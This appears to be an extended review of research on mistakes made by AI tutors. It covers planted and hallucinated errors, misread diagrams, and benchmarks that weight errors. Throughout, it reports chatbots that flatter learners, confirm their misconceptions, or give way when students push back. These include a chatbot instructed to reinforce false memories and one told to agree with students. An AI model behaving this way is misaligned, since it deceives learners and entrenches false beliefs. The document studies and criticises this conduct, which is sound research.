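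They also want the chatbot's expressions of doubt to be more credible. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. If it expresses doubt about all 100, each answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the learner has gained no new information. If it instead expresses doubt about eight of the 10 wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones, eight of the 17 doubtful answers are wrong (47%), compared with two of the 83 confident ones (about 2%). The learner can then spend a few minutes checking the 17 doubtful answers against the textbook and mostly rely on the rest.

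These numbers are invented. The second chatbot is useful only because its caveats match its mistakes fairly well. Its two confident errors might also be more dangerous than before, because the learner has good reason to trust an answer without a caveat.

### A retest after one week

No published experiment seems to have retested learners days or weeks after an AI tutor taught them a wrong concept. The closest study is *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which tested eyewitness memory. It showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then had most of them answer 25 questions about it. Five questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had come on foot.

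One group answered the questions in a written survey and another in a chat with a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a chatbot based on a large language model, instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, this chatbot told them they were correct, added more about what the camera might have recorded and praised their attention to detail. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table gives the average share of the five misleading details that people in each group misremembered.

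| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories in the last group did not fade over the week, but the control group's nearly doubled, presumably because people forgot the video and began to guess. The gap between the two groups, which is the part of the effect attributable to the chatbot, shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. About two thirds of the effect therefore remained after a week, and the published account mentions no correction of the participants during that time.

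The comparison between the two chatbots is more relevant to tutoring. Both asked the same misleading questions, but only the agreeable one praised wrong answers and built on them, much as an over-validating tutor does. This feedback added 9.6 points on the same day and 8.4 a week later. By then, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were also more confident in their false memories than those who had talked to the scripted one.

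Several of the same researchers later compared conversation with reading. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that misleading summaries produced false memories, and that misleading conversations with a chatbot produced them at a significantly higher rate. If the same is true of explanations, a wrong idea from a tutor may take hold more firmly than the same idea in a textbook.

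Remembering a video is different from understanding standard error, however. The witnesses could not watch the robbery again or work out from a general principle whether the robbers came by car. A statistics student can look up the formula, and will probably need it again within a few weeks. Using it again could expose the mistake, but it could also give the student more practice with the wrong rule, particularly if the same chatbot helps with the homework.

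## A mathematics tutor whose feedback was wrong half or all of the time

Learners did badly when the statistics chatbot misled them. But in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues report a trial with mathematics problems in which learners improved even when every piece of AI feedback they received contained an error.

The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on 12 problems covering three topics in an open-source tutoring system. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases. The fourth group received no feedback. The researchers measured learning gains by asking the same two questions before and after the practice in each lesson. They preregistered the trial, recording their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

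The errors in the mathematics trial were hallucinations, false statements that the model produced itself, whereas Li and colleagues planted the errors in their statistics chatbot. In an invented example, a learner has to solve 7x − 4 = 3x + 12. Subtracting 3x from both sides gives 4x − 4 = 12, so x is 4. A faulty tutor moves the 3x across without changing its sign, which gives 10x − 4 = 12 and an answer of 1.6. If the learner puts 1.6 back into the equation, the left side is 7.2 and the right side is 16.8, so the answer is wrong.

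Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong made significant gains, and both groups gained significantly more than learners who received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time made no significant gain. Those whose feedback was always wrong also took longer and were more confused than those who received none. The two significant gains may have differed in size, so these results do not show that wrong feedback worked as well as correct feedback.

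The published abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. Steinbach and colleagues first write that the group given only wrong feedback rated it more useful than the other two groups did, and later that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The later statement is probably correct, for two reasons. They then contrast the ratings with the learning gains, which makes sense only if the ratings fell, and learners who saw more errors also judged the feedback less accurate. Jennifer Meyer, one of the team, later wrote in *Can AI feedback help us learn better?* (2025) that motivation probably declines as feedback contains more mistakes.

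Even a reliable usefulness rating would be weak evidence of learning. In *The Future of Feedback*, a summary of a meeting of 50 researchers, Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) note a lack of evidence that learners' opinions of feedback predict how much they improve.

### Did noticing the errors help?

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the inaccuracies, spent more time on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. This is plausible for algebra. A learner who finds that 1.6 does not work may go back through the steps to find the error, which is good practice in solving equations. The longer times and lower accuracy ratings fit this explanation, but other results from the same trial fit it less well.

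The group whose feedback was wrong half the time made no significant gain, which is surprising if learners benefit both from correct feedback and from noticing errors. Perhaps learners who saw only errors soon stopped trusting the feedback and checked all of it, while those in the mixed group had to decide each time whether to believe it. The mixed group may also have improved by an amount the trial was too small to detect reliably. With about 63 learners per group, a comparison between two groups would detect a true effect size of 0.3 only about 40% of the time.

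Learners with more prior knowledge were better at noticing when feedback was wrong. If noticing errors produced the learning, these learners should have gained the most from wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to the gains. This is fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because people who score well on the first test have less room to improve.

Extra time on the task is another possible explanation. Learners who received only wrong feedback spent longer on the task, and they might have gained as much from spending that time on correct feedback or on the problems alone. The trial had no group that could separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the extra time.

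### The same questions before and after

An earlier trial shows how much people can improve on repeated questions without any explanation. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 paid online workers three questions, five practice problems and then the same three questions again. During practice, some saw hints from ChatGPT, some saw hints from human tutors and some saw none. Those without hints still saw whether each practice answer was right and could ask for the correct answer.

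| Average gain in percentage points | No hints | Human tutors' hints | ChatGPT's hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 22.7 | 20.5 | 29.5 |
| Intermediate algebra | −4.0 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| College algebra | −7.4 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Statistics | −7.6 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| All subjects | 1.9 | 11.6 | 17.0 |

In elementary algebra, people without hints improved about as much as people with hints from human tutors. All of them had finished high school, and most of them probably needed only a reminder of how to solve a simple equation. In the other subjects, people without hints did slightly worse the second time, though these drops could be due to chance.

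In Steinbach and colleagues' study, the group without feedback also saw the same questions twice, so repetition alone cannot explain why the group with only wrong feedback gained more. But because the questions were repeated, learners may have improved on equations they had already puzzled over without becoming able to solve new ones.

It may also matter whether the system in the later trial marked learners' answers right or wrong. If it did, as in the 2024 trial, learners had a reliable way to test the feedback. The system would have rejected an answer of 1.6, for example. Learners who ask a chatbot about a concept seldom get such a signal.

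Pardos and Bhandari set out to test correct hints. They asked the late-2022 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, to solve 75 problems, and reviewers rejected an average of 24 solutions (32%). Bhandari removed the faulty hints before the experiment, so the gains reflect only the correct ones. The difference in gain between ChatGPT's hints and the human tutors' could be due to chance. The ChatGPT group also scored 44% at the start, compared with 55% for people without hints, and finished only 3.5 points ahead of them. The 2025 trial, which Bhandari and Pardos also worked on, tested what happens when wrong feedback reaches learners.

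### Wrong solutions with a label

Teachers used wrong solutions deliberately long before chatbots existed. A worked example shows how to solve a problem step by step, and an incorrect worked example contains a typical mistake for students to explain. In *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013) added correct examples, incorrect examples or both to algebra students' practice software. Their results suggest that incorrect examples, alone or with correct ones, may be especially good for conceptual understanding.

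These students knew which examples were wrong. A student who sees a cross beside the 1.6 solution can look for the mistake immediately. Asking why the 3x can't just move across leads to the principle behind the method, that both sides of an equation must change by the same amount. Students don't have to detect the error themselves because the cross marks it, much as a refutation text openly rejects a misconception. A tutor that makes the same mistake by accident presents it as the correct method.

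Whether unlabelled errors do more good than harm depends partly on how many learners notice. If learners notice a share d of the errors, the good and harm balance when noticing an error helps (1 − d)/d times as much as missing one hurts. In the statistics experiment, learners probably noticed between 15% and 44% of the errors, so noticing one would have to help between 1.3 and 5.7 times as much as missing one hurts, with both effects measured against receiving a correct explanation. Steinbach and colleagues do not provide evidence of so large a benefit, because they report that wrong feedback did better than no feedback, not better than correct feedback.

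*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes the development of an AI teaching assistant, acknowledges the argument that students might learn critical thinking by catching a tutor's errors. The developers still decided to keep errors to a minimum, and this seems right. A tutor can provide the same benefit by deliberately showing students an incorrect worked example, telling them it is wrong, and helping them if they cannot find the fault.

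### Why the statistics learners did worse

The two experiments asked different questions, which may account for a good part of the disagreement.

| | Mathematics feedback | Statistics chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors came from | The model's own mistakes | The researchers planted them |
| How often learners met them | In half or all of the feedback | In some of the answers |
| Main comparison | Learners with no feedback | Learners who met no errors |
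| When researchers measured performance | On a test after practice | During practice, with the chatbot available |

Both results could be true of the same learners. People in the mathematics trial may also have made more mistakes while reading wrong feedback, and some of the statistics learners might have recovered by the time of a later test. Even so, the tasks probably made some difference.

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. All the hints that Pardos and Bhandari's reviewers rejected ended in a wrong answer, so this check would have exposed many of them. The same check doesn't work for a claim about how two quantities are related, such as "doubling the sample halves the standard error", because testing it requires the formula that the learner is trying to learn.

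*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* also found obvious errors in feedback on statistics exams. Many were one-word mistakes or wrong translations, even though the model had the instructors' correct answers.

Over-validation can hide errors in algebra too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that feedback has a negative effect when it marks a wrong answer as right, because students find this error harder to detect. The benefit that Steinbach and colleagues describe would be least likely in these cases.

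Whether learners notice an error also depends on what they already know. An adult revising school algebra, like many of Pardos and Bhandari's participants, may half remember the right method and notice that a wrong step looks odd, but someone learning about standard error for the first time has no such memory.

For anyone choosing a tutor, the most important difference may be how often it is wrong. Learners who receive only wrong feedback have many chances to discover that they should not trust it. If a tutor is wrong once in 50 replies, the other 49 give learners good reason to believe the mistake. In this respect, the group whose feedback was wrong half the time was closer to ordinary users than the group whose feedback was always wrong, and of the two, it was the one that made no significant gain. A tutor that is usually right will still do less harm overall, but learners may be less likely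 to notice each of its errors.

### Errors mixed with copying

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger trial in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. They divided nearly 1,000 high school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of direct answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

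KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on a later test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI and scored about the same on the test.

GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and it often made logical or arithmetic errors. Most students asked it for the answer and copied its response.

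The lower test scores could therefore have two causes. Some students may have learned wrong methods, and others may have learned nothing because the chatbot did their practice for them. Copying seems the more likely main cause, since a student who copies "1.6" without reading the working has not learned the faulty step. But the comparison with GPT Tutor can't confirm this, because GPT Tutor had both teachers' input, which could prevent errors, and hints, which made copying harder. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed another group whose chatbot gave direct answers that were always correct.

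### What has changed since

These error rates come from older models. Pardos and Bhandari reduced the rate even with GPT-3.5 by asking for ten solutions to each problem and using the most common answer. The share of faulty hints fell to between 0% and 2% in algebra, but only to 13% in statistics. This method removes a model's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes consistently.

A correct final answer also does not guarantee a correct explanation. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), language models got 85.5% of algebra answers right, but only 56.6% of their tutoring conversations were free of errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a later trial in five British secondary schools, human tutors supervised the AI and could catch mistakes and revise its messages before students read them.

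*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment that examined whether the benefits of AI tutoring last. More than 6,000 middle-school students took a further test a week after practising. During practice, students with an AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they answered more of those questions correctly and recovered from their own mistakes in fewer attempts. The most promising results on the later test came when the researchers built the tutor into mastery practice, which encourages students to keep going until they get several questions right in a row. Even then, the gains were only marginally significant and came mostly from material the students had practised.

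Steinbach and colleagues call for research on long-term effects and on different types of error. A test some weeks after the wrong feedback would show whether learners who noticed the mistakes still knew the right method, and how learners who missed them performed.

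## Mistakes that current AI tutors make

In the experiments with the statistics chatbot and the mathematics feedback, researchers deliberately showed learners many errors. Tutors in ordinary use make fewer, but the number depends heavily on who set up the tutor, what it teaches and what counts as an error.

### Five errors in 3,617 messages

One of the lowest reported error rates comes from a trial in British schools described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, which Google and the mathematics platform Eedi published in December 2025. They tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 used Eedi in their normal mathematics lessons. Whenever students got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of them, chosen at random, received a pre-written hint, and the other 74 chatted with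 a tutor. The researchers randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced every LearnLM draft before the student saw it.

| After the help, students | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| answered the same question correctly | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| answered at least one question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
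| answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the best test of learning, because students had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4), but students did better with either kind of chat than with the hints. The researchers did not test students later than the next unit.

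The supervising tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes. After the trial, tutors reviewed the 926 drafts that they had edited or replaced, and flagged five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts:

- **One mathematical error.** The draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3.
- **One language error.** The word "triangle" appeared in Chinese characters in the middle of an English message.
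- **Three hallucinations about the exercise.** One draft asked for three numbers when there were two. Another reported that the student had chosen "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible". The third misquoted an answer option as 0.3 instead of 0.5.

None of these mistakes would have taught a student a wrong idea about mathematics. Most were also easy to spot, since students know which answer they just chose.

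The 0.1% figure is hard to apply to other AI tutors. The reviewers looked only at drafts that a human tutor had changed, so they would not have counted errors that the tutor missed. Qualified teachers probably miss few errors in school mathematics, though some share their students' misconceptions. LearnLM also had an unusually easy job. It was given the question, an explanation of the correct answer, the student's wrong answer and the misconception that probably caused it, along with instructions to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer away. A message such as "What's 2x − 10x?" leaves little room for a false explanation.

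The supervisors corrected all five errors before students could read them, so the learning results are those of LearnLM and a teacher working together.

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, checked 1,000 replies from each of several models to students' mathematics. No teacher had corrected the replies. GPT-5's replies were free of factual errors 96.2% of the time. Its error rate of 3.8% was about 27 times the rate in the LearnLM audit. GPT-5 also judged the replies, so its own score may be too high. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano got only 38.1% of its replies right, and only 15.9% when the student's solution was wrong. A school that chooses a cheaper model could therefore end up with a much worse tutor than GPT-5's score suggests.

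### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

Many teachers now build their own chatbots by writing instructions in plain English. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (*EduWild*, October 2026) analysed 900 conversations from a platform where university educators had done this. The conversations were between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, who were all adults and mostly students. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models and the rest on GPT models.

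Incorrect content, which includes false statements, miscalculations and wrongly marked answers, appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. A typical conversation included three or four chatbot messages, so the rate per message was probably around 2% or 3%. That is close to GPT-5's rate in mathematics and roughly 15 to 20 times LearnLM's.

These conversations were less like lessons than the LearnLM chats were. Only eight of the 35 chatbots were mainly for learning, while others answered questions about a course or helped with tasks such as writing. A wrong answer about a library's opening hours would count as incorrect content but leave no misconception. Liu and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the conversations. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 45, but a model may miss a false statement that it would make itself.

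The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's instructions much more often than they made false statements. They skipped a step the teacher had asked for in 53.8% of conversations, and did something the teacher had forbidden in 16.6%. Some of these lapses could leave misconceptions uncorrected. For example, a teacher might tell the chatbot to ask what a student already thinks about photosynthesis before explaining it. If the chatbot skips that question, the student may never mention believing that plants get their food from the soil.

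Better instructions seem to reduce the errors. Liu and colleagues added standard instructions to ten of the chatbots, including one to check reasoning and admit uncertainty, and had 200 college students use either the original or the new version. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original version and 2.1% with the new one. But the new version gave away full answers too early slightly more often (9.8% against 6.0%), and the students were paid to play a role rather than studying for their own courses.

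A small study from November 2026 looked at how students react when they do notice a tutor's mistake. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text chat, one supposedly with a human and the other supposedly with an AI. The same human wrote all the messages, so the study doesn't measure how often AI tutors are wrong. In interviews, students described ten mistakes, five by each supposed tutor, such as marking a correct answer wrong. Noticing a mistake made them think less of the tutor, but they usually explained it away. One student excused the "AI" by saying that AI doesn't remember much, and another excused the "human" by saying that humans make mistakes.

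If students forgive AI tutors this easily, noticing one error may not make them check the next answer more carefully. But these mistakes were mostly minor, and the tutor often corrected them, which made students more forgiving.

### Misread diagrams

Current models are weaker at reading images than at reasoning about text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 24 models' 8,573 failed attempts by cause. Errors in seeing what was in the image, such as an object's size or the way it faced, accounted for 53% of the failures. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the image did not show directly, and only 5% from errors in abstract reasoning.

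In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), the best scores on two of the hardest skills were 45.3% for recognising text in images and 50.0% for visual reasoning. The models tested included GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright on 11 of the 21 skills. Both tests are deliberately hard, so a tutor should do much better on a clear textbook drawing, but the results suggest where it is likely to make mistakes.

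Suppose a student uploads a drawing of the Earth in June and asks which hemisphere is having summer. The tutor misreads the tilt and answers that it is the southern hemisphere, because the hemisphere that leans towards the Sun gets more direct light. The explanation of the seasons is correct, but the reading of the picture is wrong. A confident student will look at the drawing again and see the mistake, but a beginner may wrongly decide that they have misunderstood what "leans towards" means.

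Tutors could make these errors easier to catch by describing the diagram before explaining it. A student who reads "the North Pole points away from the Sun in your drawing" can check that sentence without knowing any astronomy.

Asking a second chatbot may not help a learner catch an error. When at least five models failed the same task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Different AI tutors may therefore make the same errors with diagrams, just as textbooks and an exam syllabus contained the same error about tectonic plates.

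### Praise for a wrong step

Over-validation occurs when the tutor approves a learner's error, whereas all the errors so far begin with something the tutor says about the subject.

*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in propositional logic, where a program can work out every valid step in a proof. Seven language models played the student and proposed the next step in 516 half-finished proofs from an American university course. The models then gave feedback on the steps under three conditions, seeing a different amount of the correct solution in each. This produced 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback.

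Almost all the models recognised the best next step when shown it, but they did much worse with wrong steps and with valid steps that took a longer route.

| Model | Wrong steps accepted as valid | Valid but longer steps rejected as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Large | 54.4% | 26.3% |
| o3 | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 38.6% |
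| Qwen3-32B | 28.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% | 91.1% |

Llama accepted the fewest wrong steps, but only because it rejected nearly everything that differed from the expected answer. An evaluator who measured only over-validation (accepting wrong steps) would rank Llama first, even though it would tell many students that their sound reasoning was wrong.

In one example, the simulated student started from "if not B, then not N" and concluded "if B, then not N". This is like hearing that a lamp won't light without a battery and concluding that it won't light with one either. The feedback praised this invalid step. Showing the models the full correct solution barely changed how well they judged the steps.

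These rates probably overstate the problem for a student today. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The number of pairs (516 × 7 × 3) also implies that each model gave feedback on its own steps, and a model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands a rule is likely to approve the same mistake. Real students make different mistakes, some of which the models might detect more easily.

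The study's setup helps explain LearnLM's good record. Eedi had marked the student's answer wrong before each chat began, so LearnLM did not have to decide whether to accept it.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A tutor that checks only the answer will tell a student that everything is fine even when the student reached the right answer by a wrong method. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student working out (−8) − (−5). The student takes 5 from 8 to get 3, sees negative numbers in the question, and writes −3. This is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

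Imran and Bulathwela searched 20,964 written responses by real students on Eedi and found 343 of these hidden misconceptions. Two of the 15 questions, the subtraction above and one about equivalent fractions, accounted for 71% of them. In both, a common wrong method happens to give the right answer with the numbers used. Teachers and textbook writers can therefore prevent many of these cases by choosing different numbers.

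A small model trained specially for the task detected 57% of 61 hidden misconceptions set aside for testing. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% when instructed to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers, but accuracy on these cases was only 59% with a prompt taken from earlier research. A general-purpose chatbot without instructions to look for flawed reasoning would probably miss more than the 16% that Gemini missed here.

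Detecting more hidden misconceptions also produces more false alarms. Because these misconceptions are rare, Gemini raised about four false alarms for each one it found. In a follow-up, Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, let the models say that an explanation was too short to judge. Gemini 3 Flash then detected 70.5% of the misconceptions and marked another 18% as unclear. The open model Gemma 4 detected 83.6% but raised about eight false alarms for each detection.

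This is too many alarms for a teacher who has to follow up each one. For a tutor working alone, a false alarm only means asking a student to explain a correct answer, which is a useful exercise. Imran and Bulathwela therefore call the missed misconception "the expensive error" for such a tutor. This is a judgment about teaching, and they did not measure what happened to the students whose misconceptions went unnoticed.

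### Students who push back

A tutor may recognise a mistake and still approve it when the student objects to the correction. The 14.1% failure rate that Kasneci and Kasneci reported comes from their benchmark EduFrameTrap, which contains 360 misconceptions, 60 from each of six subjects. In each conversation, a scripted student states the misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. Only the tutor's second reply counts. Each conversation has nine versions because the student can use three kinds of pressure, each in a tentative, neutral or sure tone.

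The two models validated misconceptions at almost the same overall rate, but different kinds of pressure led them to do so. The table shows each model's rates on the 252 misconceptions reserved for the final test.

| The student's pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced jargon that does not apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Claims that notes or a teacher agree | 16.8% | 15.3% |
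| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Some combinations of subject and student tactic were much worse. Claude gave way to jargon in 30.2% of the chemistry conversations, and GPT-5.2 gave way to pleas for reassurance in 28.6% of the economics conversations. GPT-5.2's results varied little with how sure the student sounded. Claude gave way to jargon most often when the student sounded tentative (27.0%), so it was not simply deferring to apparent experts.

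The true rates may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases where the judges disagreed and found that the tutor had given way in 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were failures. If a tenth of all the passed replies were failures, the overall failure rate would be about 23%, though a sample of 98 leaves a wide margin of error.

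However, the rates apply only to students who push for agreement, and no one knows how often real students do this. Both models are also about a year old.

Some softness is reasonable, because a student may be right that the teacher uses a different convention, and a blunt correction can make a nervous learner give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and count a reply as a failure only if it validates the misconception or substantially blurs the correction. A tutor can say that many people find the topic confusing and that the notes may contain a mistake, without agreeing that a thrown ball carries a store of force.

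### Novices who did not notice

Benchmarks measure what the tutor writes, but *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) looked at how it affects people. In the study, 24 undergraduates who had just learned the basics of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one was told to agree with the student's beliefs.

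Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not clearly different from no improvement.

Before and after each task, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). When they started with a wrong belief, their ratings moved significantly towards the truth with the ordinary chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. But the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The difference was in how strongly they held their beliefs, so the study is only modest evidence about misconceptions. It also ended the same day, after 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot.

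Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. Twelve saw no difference, and five noticed something else, such as the formatting. They rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. Some blamed themselves, like the student who thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because of the questions they had asked it.

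Human tutors can also approve wrong answers. In Vu and colleagues' study, a student said that a program removed everything except text, when it actually removed the text, and the tutor accepted this description. The student noticed the mistake only when the tutor showed some model answers. Showing a model answer after every problem might also expose some of an AI tutor's false approvals, if the model answer comes from a reliable source and the student compares it with their own.

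### Does agreement cost more than a new error?

There are good reasons to think that an AI tutor does more harm by confirming a misconception the learner already has than by teaching a new false fact, but much of the argument for this is inference.

The best-supported claim is that learners seldom notice an AI tutor's mistakes, as most students in Bo and colleagues' study did not. Some direct evidence also suggests that agreement strengthens false beliefs, since praise for false answers about the robbery video left people with more false memories a week later.

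The same may happen with concepts such as force or negative numbers, but this is an inference. The theory of storage strength predicts it, but Bo and colleagues found that wrong beliefs stayed roughly the same after people used the sycophantic chatbot, rather than growing stronger.

Over-validation also wastes a chance to correct an existing misconception, which introducing a false fact about a new topic does not, though that does damage too. Identifying the misconception is usually the hard part, and a learner who writes a wrong idea into a chat has already revealed it. If the tutor approves the idea, the learner may not mention it again.

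The main counterargument is that over-validation may leave learners no worse off than having no tutor, because they already had the misconception. A new false fact, by contrast, can mislead someone who would otherwise have learned the topic correctly. How harmful over-validation looks therefore depends partly on the comparison. It looks very harmful compared with a good human tutor, who would probably have corrected the misconception. If the learner would otherwise have studied alone without feedback, the only harm is whatever the tutor's approval adds.

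Teachers and textbook writers are most likely to address common misconceptions. That is little help to an adult learning alone, who has a reason to stop checking once the AI tutor has stated the misconception as fact.

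## How existing evaluations weight errors by severity

Suppose two AI tutors each give 1,000 replies. Tutor A makes 30 arithmetic slips, and tutor B gives six wrong causal explanations. On a simple count, B is better. If a wrong explanation counts ten times as much as a slip, B has 60 error points to A's 30, so A is better. The two tie when the ratio is five. Anyone who ranks the tutors therefore assumes a ratio above or below five, even if they only count errors, which sets the ratio at one.

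Most developers of tutoring benchmarks have left this ratio at one or set it by judgment. Evaluators of translations and of medical advice do grade errors by severity, but the numbers they use are less well founded than they may appear.

### Harm rates and yes-or-no labels

In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models and GPT-5-mini as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They divided the ways a tutor can damage learning into 11 dimensions and 48 sub-risks, then generated 3,135 single student questions and 2,820 longer conversations meant to provoke them. Three other models decided by majority vote whether each response was unsafe. The harm rate for a dimension is the share of responses judged unsafe.

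Most of the dimensions have little to do with false statements. If a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, a tutor that answers "No, x = 5" and writes out the full solution is correct but counts as unsafe, because the student has nothing left to work out. False content falls mainly under informational–semantic risk, which covers invented facts and pseudoscience, misleading scientific explanations (including wrong causal mechanisms), distorted accounts of history or ethics, and one-sided claims. Another dimension includes the sub-risk "unverified authority", in which a tutor confidently states something inaccurate and the student accepts it.

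Hazra and colleagues justify the informational category by arguing that misinformation takes far more effort to correct than to prevent. The score does not reflect that effort, so an invented date and a wrong explanation of force each count as one unsafe response. The colours in the results tables are labelled "severity" but show only how high each rate is.

The lack of weights matters when someone averages the dimensions. In the physics conversations, GPT-5-mini had an informational harm rate of 0%, and Llama 3 8B had a rate of 31%. Averaged over all 11 dimensions, their harm rates are 74% and 77%, which makes them look almost equally harmful. If the informational dimension counted ten times as much as each of the others, the averages would be 41% and 57%.

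These rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the student messages were designed to provoke failures. The average informational harm rate fell from about 61% for single questions to 12% in conversations. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the models stay factual. But the conversations also used different messages, which escalated towards a targeted failure such as giving away the answer, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

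In *EduEVAL-DB*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) argue that factual errors do particular damage in education because of the illusory truth effect and the difficulty of unlearning misconceptions, and they give this as a reason for checking facts. Their dataset has 854 short explanations of 139 school questions, written by human teachers and by a language model playing six kinds of teacher. One of the six, the "Confidently Inaccurate Teacher", is fluent and assertive but introduces factual errors. Each explanation gets a yes-or-no label for each of five risks: factual errors, missing depth, irrelevant material, the wrong level for the student, and ideological bias. The label for factual errors records whether an error is present, but not how severe it is.

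A yes-or-no label has the advantage that a machine can often apply it reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the dataset's factual labels on only 1.2% of the 715 explanations, but it disagreed with the labels for missing depth on 32%. Part of that gap may come from the labels, which mostly follow from the role the model was playing when it wrote the explanation. An explanation written in the role of a good teacher could still leave something out, since none was longer than 400 characters. Even so, evaluators should expect a tutor's omissions to be harder to judge than its factual errors.

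### Weighted checklists

*TUTORBENCH* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses weights. Subject experts wrote a separate checklist for each of 1,490 tutoring tasks, with 15,220 criteria in total. A critical criterion is worth 5 points and a minor one is worth 1. Some criteria describe bad behaviour and are worth −5. A model's score on a task is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

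One task shows a student's unfinished calculation of a standard deviation and asks for a hint. Three of its criteria are that the response explains why to take the square root of the variance (5 points), has a clear layout (1 point) and reveals the final answer of 2.74 (−5 points). On these three alone, a clearly laid-out response that explains the square root and withholds the answer scores 6 out of 6. Giving away the answer as well lowers the score to 1 out of 6, and so does withholding the answer but never mentioning the square root, so the criteria penalize too much help and the omission of an important idea equally.

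The checklist has no fixed penalty for a false statement. Srinivasa and colleagues tag some criteria as tests of truthfulness, but they use the tags to analyse results, not to weight errors. A tutor loses 5 points for an error that breaks a critical criterion and 1 point for an error that breaks a minor one. If the tutor makes a mistake that the expert did not anticipate and no criterion covers, it may not lower the score.

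### A gate against a graduated penalty

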